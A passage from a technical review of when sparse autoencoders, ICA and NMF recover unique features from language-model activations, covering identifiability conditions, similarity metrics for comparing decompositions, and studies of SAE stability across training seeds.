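Song and colleagues tested the argument on 50,000 synthetic activations, each a mixture of 3 of 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions. Hillar and Sommer's bounds for similar data give at least a 95% chance of a unique answer with 44,800 activations. The TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones. The standard SAE's atoms averaged only 0.63, so it missed the single answer even though one existed.

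### Coherence and restricted isometry

The spark condition assumes exact reconstruction. Real SAEs have some reconstruction error, so their atoms must also be far enough from linear dependence that a small change in the activation cannot correspond to a large change in the codes.

One measure of this is coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms of length one, ignoring sign. If the coherence is μ, any 2k atoms are linearly independent when (2k − 1)μ < 1. For k = 40, this condition requires a coherence below 0.013. But by the Welch bound, 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033, so an SAE of this size cannot meet the condition, whatever the network represents.

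The restricted isometry property is less pessimistic because it considers whole groups of atoms. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below 1. A code and the activation it produces then have similar lengths. Applied to the difference between two codes, the inequality on the left ensures that similar activations have similar codes.

The atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared length 2. The first produces (1.6, 0.8), with squared length 3.2, and the second produces (0.4, −0.8), with squared length 0.8. Both of these squared lengths differ from 2 by 60%, so δ = 0.6. A third atom in the same plane would raise δ to at least 1 for codes that use all three, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

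Random atoms satisfy the property in relatively few dimensions. The number needed is proportional to k log(m/k), and this expression is about 185 for k = 40 and m = 4,096 atoms. But trained atoms are not random, and SAEs often learn nearly opposite pairs, which have a coherence of almost 1. Testing a trained dictionary directly is impractical because the property concerns every possible set of atoms.

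### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues used these ideas to ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must agree. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can check this on a real network because the definition does not refer to true features. It is a weaker requirement than finding the true features.

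Their Theorem 3.2 shows that stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes. For the dictionary it constructs, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. A small version has k = 2 and four atoms in one plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) can be reconstructed from the first two atoms with codes of 1 and 1, or from the last two with codes of 0.75 and 0.75. Both options give the same reconstruction error. An L1 penalty would favour the second, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

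The construction is extreme because all the atoms lie in a subspace of only k dimensions. For the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, that would mean 4,096 atoms in 40 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Their experiments suggest that it matters in practice, since retrained SAEs agreed less on which atoms were active than on the atoms themselves.

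Theorem 3.6 gives conditions under which both must nearly agree. It replaces restricted isometry with an approximate version, which applies only to the atoms that are active on either of two inputs in the data. Combinations that never occur no longer matter. The main conditions, which both SAEs must meet, are:

- **Small error.** The SAE reconstructs every activation to within a small distance ε.
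- **Approximate restricted isometry.** The inequality above holds, with δ below 1, for the atoms active on any two inputs taken together.
- **Rich combinations.** For every atom, there are two inputs on which it is the only active atom in common. For every pair of atoms, there are also two inputs with no active atoms in common, each containing one of the pair.
- **Diverse amounts.** When a set of atoms is active, their codes vary enough to fill out all k dimensions.

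The proof extends the argument about planes. Inputs with the same active atoms lie near a flat k-dimensional patch. Because their codes are diverse, the other SAE must have a patch in nearly the same position. Two patches that share one atom meet in a line, so the matching patches in the other SAE must also share exactly one atom, close to that line. Once the atoms match, the codes must match too. The possible difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero as ε does.

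Current SAEs are far from meeting the error condition. For k = 40 and activations of length one, the theorem's bound on ε is less than 0.7% of the activation's length, even if all the atoms in use were perpendicular. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 41% of the length. Their most accurate variant had a typical error of about 38%. The bound is a worst case, so these SAEs may still be stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

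Their measurements of restricted isometry do not settle the matter either. They calculated how far the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix for sets of 80 atoms were from 1, the value for perpendicular atoms. The average squared distance was 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 for a variant trained with a penalty on this quantity. But if one combination of the 80 atoms cancelled out completely, it would add only about 0.0125 to the average, even though δ would be at least 1 and the theorem would not apply. A low average therefore suggests better-conditioned atoms but does not establish that the theorem's condition holds.

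Nelson and colleagues found a mistake in the first version of the theorem after the paper was accepted, when they translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption about diverse amounts guaranteed a varied set of inputs with the same active atoms in one SAE, but the proof needed inputs that also shared their active atoms in the other. The corrected assumption requires the codes to be spread over a region with positive volume. Lean has checked the matching of patches, atoms and codes, while the step from the new assumption about probabilities to the varied inputs rests on a written proof.

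### Pure examples and scattered codes

NMF's best-known condition is separability, which requires each component to appear alone in at least one activation. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to hyperspectral imaging, where a pixel usually records a mixture of materials and researchers assume that each material has one "pure pixel". If these single-component activations exist, the atoms are the most extreme directions in the data, and every other activation lies between them.

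Pure examples alone do not make ordinary NMF unique. If the matrix M has no negative entries, the codes ZM stay non-negative, so only the requirement that the atoms M⁻¹D also be non-negative can rule out M. It does so only if the atoms contain enough zeros. Separable NMF instead requires each atom to be an activation in the data, up to scale, and it needs pure examples only in the codes.

The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability. With three components, we can rescale each activation's codes to sum to 1, which makes it a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure components. Separability requires a point at every corner. The weaker condition requires the points to enclose the triangle's inscribed circle and to meet a mild technical requirement. Three components satisfy it if each pair occurs together in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3, even if no component ever occurs alone.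 Mixing each pair only in equal amounts is not enough, because the midpoints of the sides do not enclose the circle. With only two components, the condition is the same as separability.

*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) shows that an exact NMF is unique if both the codes and the atoms are sufficiently scattered and the number of components equals the rank of the data. For the atoms, this condition depends on how each neuron's weights are distributed across components, and it is easier to meet when the atoms leave many neurons out. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that most datasets do not satisfy separability in both factors. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) adds that even sufficient scattering, a weaker condition, is unlikely to hold for both, because one factor is typically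 sparse and the other often is not. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as sparsity or a preference for atoms that enclose the data as tightly as possible.

Semi-NMF with two or more components never has a single answer without added constraints. Its atoms can have either sign, so any invertible M with non-negative entries gives another valid solution. The result of Shafran and colleagues' work on groups of neurons therefore depends on their limit on how many neurons an atom may contain. That limit may narrow the set of solutions, but the theorems for NMF do not cover it.

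### Conditions that language models probably break

Klindt and colleagues argue that networks satisfy at least the basic assumption of these theorems. They assume that a limited set of hidden variables, such as which objects appear in a picture, generates the data. Identifiability theory then implies that a network trained to classify the data represents those variables up to a linear transformation, provided that the classification depends on all of them and the activations preserve them. Sparse coding could undo the transformation. They acknowledge that assuming such variables exist is controversial, and suggest that one can instead think of features as extracted from the data.

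Even if this is right, language-model activations probably violate the more specific conditions. ICA's conditions are the least plausible, since a network probably has more features than dimensions, and those features probably aren't independent. ICA also allows at most one Gaussian feature, which may be a problem. Liu and Han found some nearly Gaussian components in their audit, and if several are exactly Gaussian, ICA's choice of directions among them is arbitrary.

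For dictionary learning, Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because related features have related directions. Features that form a hierarchy also violate the condition on combinations. For example, the feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature for an initial S, so no two inputs have only the "short" feature in common.

NMF can't be applied directly to most language-model activations, because they have negative entries. Separability would be doubtful even without that problem. A word's activation presumably reflects its meaning, grammatical role and context at once, so there may be no token that contains only one feature. The scattering condition is more realistic, because it only requires each component to be absent often enough and in enough different combinations.

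One response is to change the language model by fine-tuning it together with an SAE while pushing the SAE's atoms to be perpendicular, as in work that Barez and colleagues describe. This gives each activation a unique code and makes the decomposition of the modified model more reliable, but it doesn't show what the original model represented.

### Two features and two neurons

This example shows what happens when the conditions hold and when one fails. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, with atoms a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Each feature has a code of 1 whenever it is present.

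- **Case 1.** Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other. The activation is zero in 81% of inputs, a in 9%, b in 9% and a + b = (1.6, 0.8) in 1%.
- **Case 2.** Feature a is present in 20% of inputs, and b in half of those. The activation is zero in 80% of inputs, a in 10% and a + b in 10%. Feature b never occurs alone.

With unlimited data and two components, the methods return the following atoms, up to scale.

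| Method | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | a and b | within 3 degrees of a and a + b |
| Sparse coding with an L1 penalty | a and b | a and a + b |
| Separable NMF | a and b | a and a + b |
| Ordinary NMF | a, and any direction from b to (0, 1) | a, and any direction from a + b to (0, 1) |

In case 1, all of ICA's conditions hold. Each feature's code has an excess kurtosis of 5.11, which falls to 2.56 for an equal mixture of two features, so searching for non-Gaussian directions finds the features' true directions.

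Sparse coding also recovers both features. The table shows the average L1 penalty per input for three pairs of atoms that reconstruct the data exactly. The atoms are scaled to length one, and the codes can be positive or negative.

| Atoms | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| a and a + b | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Separable NMF finds a and b in case 1 because each occurs alone and all the other activations lie between them. Ordinary NMF determines only a, since any other choice for that atom would either fail to reconstruct a or need a negative entry. The other atom can be b, (0, 1) or anything in between. The atoms do not meet the scattering condition because, although the second neuron is active only in b, no neuron is active only in a.

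In case 1, giving an SAE a third atom can make its answer worse. If the extra atom points along a + b, the SAE can reconstruct an input that contains both features with one code of 1.79 instead of two codes of 1. This lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.200 to 0.198. No dictionary of any size can do better, because with atoms of length one, the penalty for an activation is at least the activation's length. The penalty therefore favours a separate component for a coincidence that occurs in 1% of inputs. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would need the extra atom, but with k = 2 it would gain nothing from it, since a and b already reconstruct every input.

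Case 2 violates both the independence assumption and the condition on combinations. Sparse coding now returns a and a + b because each activation then needs only one atom. This gives a loss of 0.279, compared with 0.300 for the true pair, and again no dictionary could achieve a lower loss. Separable NMF returns the same atoms because feature b never appears alone, which leaves a and a + b as the most extreme activations in the data.

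ICA gives almost the same answer for a different reason. It only returns uncorrelated codes, so it cannot return the true codes, which have a correlation of 0.67. If the atoms are a and a + b, the codes are never active together, and their correlation is only −0.11. Whitening removes this remaining correlation, which rotates the atoms slightly. FastICA with parallel updates returns one atom 2.8 degrees from a and another 0.8 degrees from a + b.

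All three methods therefore agree in case 2, and none returns b. The closest atom, along a + b, is about 27 degrees from b. The example is unusually simple because the amounts are fixed. If the amount of b varied independently of a, inputs with both features would spread over a range of directions, and a single atom could fit them only approximately.

The component for a + b is active on exactly the inputs that contain b, so a person who looked at its examples would reasonably label it "b". But adding its atom to an activation would also add a. The component for a has the right atom but is inactive on half the inputs that contain a, as in feature absorption.

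More data would not correct either component. A network with features a and b, where b occurs only alongside a, produces the same activations as a network with features a and a + b, which never occur together. Any method that uses only the activations must give the same answer for both networks.

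## How to measure whether two decompositions agree

Real dictionaries have thousands of atoms in no particular order, too many to compare by eye, so a comparison needs a rule for pairing components and a score for each pair. The score can be based on the atoms, the codes, or how the network's output changes when researchers remove a component. The same pair can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

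### Matching atoms

The most common score is the cosine of the angle between an atom u from one dictionary and an atom v from the other:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two atoms is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Comparisons that involve ICA usually ignore the sign, because ICA's signs are arbitrary.

Suppose the dictionaries U and V have m_U and m_V atoms. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each atom in U with the most similar atom in V and averages the scores:

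NN(U → V) = (1/m_U) Σ_i max_j |cos(u_i, v_j)|

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this measure, without the absolute value, to a 2022 report on SAEs. It allows several atoms in U to share a partner. One-to-one matching does not, and the Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the set of pairs with the highest total. Song and colleagues report the average over these pairs, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

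MCC(U, V) = (1/n) max_M Σ_(i,j)∈M |cos(u_i, v_j)|, with n = min(m_U, m_V)

Here M is any set of n pairs that uses no atom twice. Despite its name, this version of the MCC compares only atoms and computes no correlation over inputs.

For example, let U contain (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and let V contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both atoms in U are closest to (1, 0), with cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the nearest-neighbour score is 0.9. One-to-one matching has to pair (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1), which lowers the average to 0.8.

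The choice of rule hardly matters for two SAEs of the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules classified nearly the same components as matched, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. The choice matters more when the dictionaries differ in size.

### The direction of the comparison

Suppose an SAE for GPT-2 Small has 32,768 atoms, of which 768 are exact copies of the ICA atoms and the other 32,000 are unrelated. Matching from ICA to the SAE gives a perfect score of 1. The MCC is also 1, because n is 768 and the unmatched SAE atoms do not count. Matching from the SAE to ICA gives about 0.15, because most SAE atoms have only chance matches.

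Matching ICA's components to the SAE's shows whether the SAE contains them, and matching in the other direction shows whether ICA covers the SAE's components. Liu and Han matched only from ICA to the SAE, so their scores don't measure how much of the SAE's dictionary ICA missed.

### Chance levels

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Nearest-neighbour matching selects the best of m candidates, so even random atoms score higher than that. The largest absolute cosine between a given direction and m random atoms is roughly

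√(2 ln(2m) / d)

This is about 0.17 for 32,768 atoms in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, and 0.095 for 16,384 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The formula slightly overestimates the typical value, which is closer to 0.15 for GPT-2 Small.

In small synthetic tests, the chance level can be much higher. Two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions have an MCC of about 0.6, so the standard SAE's score of 0.63 in Song and colleagues' experiment was close to chance. In 768 dimensions, an average cosine of about 0.6 is about four times the chance level, but Nelson and colleagues still regarded it as a failure because it corresponds to an angle of more than 45 degrees. A score far above chance can therefore still be too low to show that two methods found the same components.

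The formula also assumes that atoms are equally likely to point in any direction, which is often false:

- **Uneven activations.** If the atoms lie mostly within 100 of the 768 dimensions, the chance level for 32,768 atoms rises above 0.4.
- **A shared offset.** Brzozowski and Chung ran k-means on activations from Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.362 between different cluster centres. Subtracting the mean activation first lowered it to 0.002. Methods that do not subtract the mean can therefore appear to agree because their atoms all contain it.
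- **Non-negative atoms.** Two vectors whose entries are the absolute values of random Gaussian numbers have a cosine of about 0.64, even without a search for the best match. NMF atoms with many zeros have a lower chance level, but it is still above that of signed atoms.

A better baseline repeats the whole comparison on data with no features to find. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained control SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. Any agreement with a control SAE must come from the covariance or the method. A frozen-decoder baseline, whose atoms stay random, is simpler but does not reproduce the uneven spread of the activations.

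### The 0.7 threshold

Many studies count two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used this threshold to decide whether a component of a larger SAE added anything to a smaller one. They inserted components one at a time into the smaller SAE, which was trained on GPT-2 Small. Components whose highest cosine similarity to any existing component was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while more similar ones tended to increase it by duplicating existing components. They chose the threshold through exploratory analysis and used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Their evidence supports 0.7 as a rough test of redundancy in one model, but redundant components need not represent the same feature.

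The threshold cannot distinguish a feature from a blend of two features. If "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular atoms of length one, their sum has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for both. An unequal blend is even closer to one of them. If the two atoms are 60 degrees apart, an equal blend has a cosine of 0.87 with each. Leask and colleagues found that some components of larger SAEs had high cosines with several components of a smaller one, so these components may be blends.

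Matches at this level are also not transitive. A "cat" feature matches a "cat plus dog" feature, which matches a "dog" feature, but "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of zero. Two methods could therefore each match the same SAE without having any features in common.

The threshold is more useful for ranking methods than for counting features. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several types of SAE, stricter thresholds reduced the number of components that reappeared between runs but didn't change the ranking of the SAE types.

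### Comparing groups of atoms

Two methods may find the same plane but choose different atoms within it. For example, rotating the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees leaves every cosine at 0.707 in absolute value, even though both pairs span the same plane. To measure this kind of agreement, let the rows of P and Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span two r-dimensional subspaces. Their overlap is

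‖PQᵀ‖² / r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and r/d on average for random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar measure, calculating how much of the variation among one run's atoms the main directions of another run's atoms could explain.

This measure is informative only for groups of atoms that span a small part of the space. A full ICA dictionary and almost any overcomplete SAE both span all d dimensions, so their overlap is 1 whatever their atoms are.

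Measures that compare whole representations have a similar limitation. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, for example, measure whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both systems. If two decompositions both reconstruct the activations well, their reconstructions will score close to 1 even if they share no atoms. These measures can also miss features that two networks have in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that represent the same features along unrelated random directions. By its formula, two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would score only about 0.09.

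### Comparing codes

Codes show when a component is active, which the atom alone does not. Let z_i(x) be the code of component i for input x, and let z′_j(x) be the code of component j from the other method. Their correlation over inputs is

r_ij = Σ_x (z_i(x) − z̄_i)(z′_j(x) − z̄′_j) / √(Σ_x (z_i(x) − z̄_i)² · Σ_x (z′_j(x) − z̄′_j)²)

where the bars denote averages. Because the formula does not use the atoms, it works even when the two methods use different coordinates.

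A threshold of 0.7 has the same weakness here as it does for atoms. Suppose an SAE splits a rare on-off component into two features that are active on different inputs, each half as often as the original. Each feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, so both pass the threshold.

Nelson and colleagues also measured whether two SAEs activate the same components. After matching the atoms, they divided the number of components active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. If each SAE has 40 active components and 30 are active in both, this ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. ICA needs a cut-off for counting a component as active, since almost all its codes are non-zero.

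Shuffling the inputs may set the chance level for correlations too low. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) compared SAE codes with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave, in networks trained to solve differential equations. The codes and the quantities both varied smoothly over space and time, so the correlations for every quantity were well above those in the shuffled data. Patil et al. therefore repeated the analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations for comparison. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also related, so shuffling tokens could cause the same problem in language models.

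### Removing matched components

Another test is whether removing either component has the same effect on the network. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched their atoms one-to-one. He removed a component from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the output. He then did the same for its match, which gave a change δ′. The output error is

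Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the error was at most 0.25, and between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. When he gave each component another component's match, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

The same calculation at the layer where the SAE operates shows how atoms and codes combine. For atoms of length one, the error there is

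1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of codes, and r is the length of the second list divided by that of the first. If the atoms are identical and the codes have the same overall size but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1, the same as if the second component had no effect at all.

The lowest possible error for given c and ρ is 1 − c²ρ². A pair with c = 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, however well its codes match. An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

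The error at the layer takes much less computation to calculate because it does not require running the later layers. It correctly predicted whether a pair would pass the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair repeatedly passed at the layer and failed at the output, with errors on new images of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output.

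### When atoms and codes disagree

Atoms can match even when codes differ, because an SAE's encoder learns separately from its decoder. Li demonstrated this by shuffling the encoder directions among the components while leaving the atoms in place. Every atom still had a perfect match, but none of the 640 pairs passed the output test. Codes may also differ without shuffling, for example when a more specific component absorbs some of another component's inputs in only one of the two SAEs. Several sets of codes may also fit the activations equally well, as Nelson and colleagues proved for some dictionaries.

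The reverse happened in case 2 of the worked example, where feature b occurred only alongside feature a. Suppose one method returned a and b, and another returned a and a + b. The components for b and a + b are active on the same inputs, so their codes have a correlation of 1. Their atoms have a cosine of 0.89, well above the usual threshold. But removing the a + b component also removes a, so the error at the layer is 1 when b is the reference. When a + b is the reference, the same difference gives an error of only 0.31 because the denominator is larger, so the result again depends on the direction of the comparison.

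### Converting components before comparing them

Two methods can match perfectly and still get a low score if the comparison mixes different kinds of quantities. Each row of the table compares a component with itself.

| Mismatch | Score | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction of "cat" against its atom, with "car" 60 degrees away | 0.87 | 1 |
| Atom in standardised coordinates against the same atom in the original ones | 0.77 | 1 |
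| Signed code against its positive side only | 0.73 | 1 |

A comparison should match atoms with atoms, or reading directions with reading directions. For SAEs, atoms (decoder directions) seem more reliable than reading directions (encoder directions). *Mechanistic Permutability*, a 2024 paper on matching SAE components across layers, reports that matching by encoder directions alone performed poorly, while matching by atoms alone did as well as using both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter rule, counting a component as shared only if both kinds of matching paired it with the same component, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

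Atoms fitted to differently preprocessed activations have to be converted to common coordinates before they can be compared. In the second row, the neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 10, so an atom (0.71, 0.71) fitted to standardised activations corresponds to (0.71, 7.1) in the original coordinates. Patil and colleagues convert atoms by multiplying each entry by the neuron's standard deviation. For atoms fitted to whitened activations, the conversion is the inverse of the whitening transformation. The choice of common coordinates affects the similarity, since "cat" and "car" have a cosine of 0.5 in the original space and 0 after whitening. Scaling each activation to length one, as Liu and Han did, does not change what an atom's direction means, but it divides every code by the length of the activation.

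To compare semi-NMF components from an MLP with SAE atoms from the residual stream, researchers need to use the directions that the components write to the residual stream. Otherwise, they can compare only the codes.

**Signs.** The last row uses the earlier example of a code that is zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16. The SAE represents this code with two components, and one-to-one matching would also leave one of them without a partner. Splitting each ICA component into a positive and a negative side, with opposite atoms, solves both problems. Liu and Han split components this way when they tested how well ICA codes predict properties of a text, but they used absolute cosine to match atoms.

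### A minimum set of measures

A comparison between two methods should convert the components to common coordinates and then report at least:

1. the distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines in both directions, because an average of 0.6 could mean that every pair scores 0.6 or that half score 1 and half 0.2;
2. the MCC, with the number of components left unmatched in the larger dictionary;
3. the correlation between the codes of each matched pair, on inputs that neither method used for fitting;
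4. the output error when researchers remove each component of a matched pair, for a random sample of pairs and in both directions;
5. the same scores for a control, such as components fitted to Gaussian data with the same covariance.

If few atoms match individually, the overlap between the subspaces spanned by related groups of atoms can show whether the methods have divided the same part of the space differently.

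## Whether one method agrees with itself across runs

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If two runs use the same network, data and settings but different seeds, any difference between their components comes from chance. This run-to-run variation is the baseline for comparing methods. If two runs of an SAE share only half their components, that variation is enough to explain a similar mismatch between an SAE and ICA.

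Suppose two methods estimate the same feature direction with independent random errors, which are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. If two runs of the first method have a cosine similarity of s₁ and two runs of the second have a cosine similarity of s₂, the expected cosine similarity between the methods is √(s₁s₂). With s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 0.5, this is 0.63. The two methods can therefore match each other better than the less stable one matches itself, but not better than the more stable one does. A value well below √(s₁s₂) would suggest that the methods are estimating different directions.

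### One seed against another

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar atoms from different seeds on GPT-2 Small. They also trained SAEs "end to end", to preserve the network's output instead of the activations themselves, and these learned quite different atoms from different seeds. When the SAEs also had to reproduce the activations of later layers, different seeds again gave similar atoms. Many dictionaries can thus preserve the network's output about equally well, so this criterion alone does not determine the atoms.

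In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict rule, which requires both the atoms and the reading directions to match, the two SAEs shared 42% of their components. SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most components had either a close counterpart or a very poor one.

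Additional runs contained counterparts for some of the remaining components, but not all. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the components in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share was falling slowly as more SAEs were compared, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

Some of the unmatched components were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The cosine similarity between this component and its assigned partner in the other SAE was about 0.10. A single run can therefore miss components that a person would find meaningful.

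Paulo and Belrose found less feature sharing between runs when an SAE had more atoms or more active components, and more after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. They attribute the instability to the loss function's many local minima.

According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Researchers who match Gemma Scope components across layers may therefore find more agreement than they would if each SAE had started from a different seed.

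### Higher agreement under another measure

Four months later, Song and colleagues argued that high consistency is achievable. Their TopK SAEs, also trained on Pythia-160M, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms. The two studies measured different things in different settings, so their results are less contradictory than they appear.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
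|---|---|---|
| Result on Pythia-160M | 42% shared | average cosine of 0.80 |
| What must match | atoms and reading directions | atoms only |
| Activations | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream at layer 8 |
| Number of atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |

Song and colleagues report that 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Combined with the average cosine of 0.80, this implies that at least about half of the pairs passed the usual threshold of 0.7, which is compatible with the 42% found with a stricter rule and a larger dictionary. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each SAE design and reported the most consistent one, so 0.80 describes a well-tuned SAE rather than a typical one.

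Both studies found that components active more often tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine was 0.51 for components active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Paulo and Belrose found exceptions, including unmatched components that were active more often than many shared ones.

Agreement between runs also depends on the number of atoms. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features. With 80 features and 160 atoms, the SAE matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the surplus atoms had no features to represent. With 800 features and 80 atoms, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. A dictionary can therefore be unstable because it is too large or too small, and nobody knows the right size for a language model.

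The studies disagree about which design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many rarely active components, which lowered its average stability.

### Ninety-six runs

Two or three runs show how many components recur, but give only a rough idea of how reliably any one component recurs. In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active components. For each atom in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75.

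Individual components varied widely around this average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a component stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and about 10% were unstable. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

To find out how much the unstable components matter, the researchers set groups of codes to zero. Unstable components were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four times as many unstable components, which more than compensated for the difference. Even so, removing the unstable components barely affected the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Removing the stable ones harmed both much more.

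This is good evidence that two SAEs can agree on most of what matters for reconstruction while sharing a modest fraction of their components. It is weaker evidence that unstable components are unimportant, because the test averages over ordinary text, and a component that matters a great deal on a few rare inputs would barely change the average. Many of the unstable components were active on word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often corresponded to phrases or grammatical roles.

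Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs at the same layer with the same number of atoms. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Design | Average active components | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
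| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose on the ranking of ReLU and TopK, and on the effect of allowing more active components. Much of the table looks like a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the last two rows do not fit. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable components, although it used more active components.

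Stability also varied widely between layers and models, so no single figure describes SAEs in general. With 16,384 atoms, the unstable share was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 model with random weights, and almost no components were stable across runs. Stability therefore depends on structure that the language model acquires in training. That structure could still be a statistical pattern in the activations that the model does not use.

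### Unstable atoms in a shared region

An unstable atom may be noise, or it may come from one of many ways to divide a region of activation space that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. By their measure, the unstable atoms of one SAE fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also account well for the unstable atoms in other runs.

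Chance could explain much of this overlap, since two random 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space already overlap by 0.59. In a more convincing test, they trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable atoms from their directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. It worked almost as well there, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7 out of 1. Guessing would score far lower, because unstable atoms are a small minority. Different runs therefore place their unstable atoms in similar regions.

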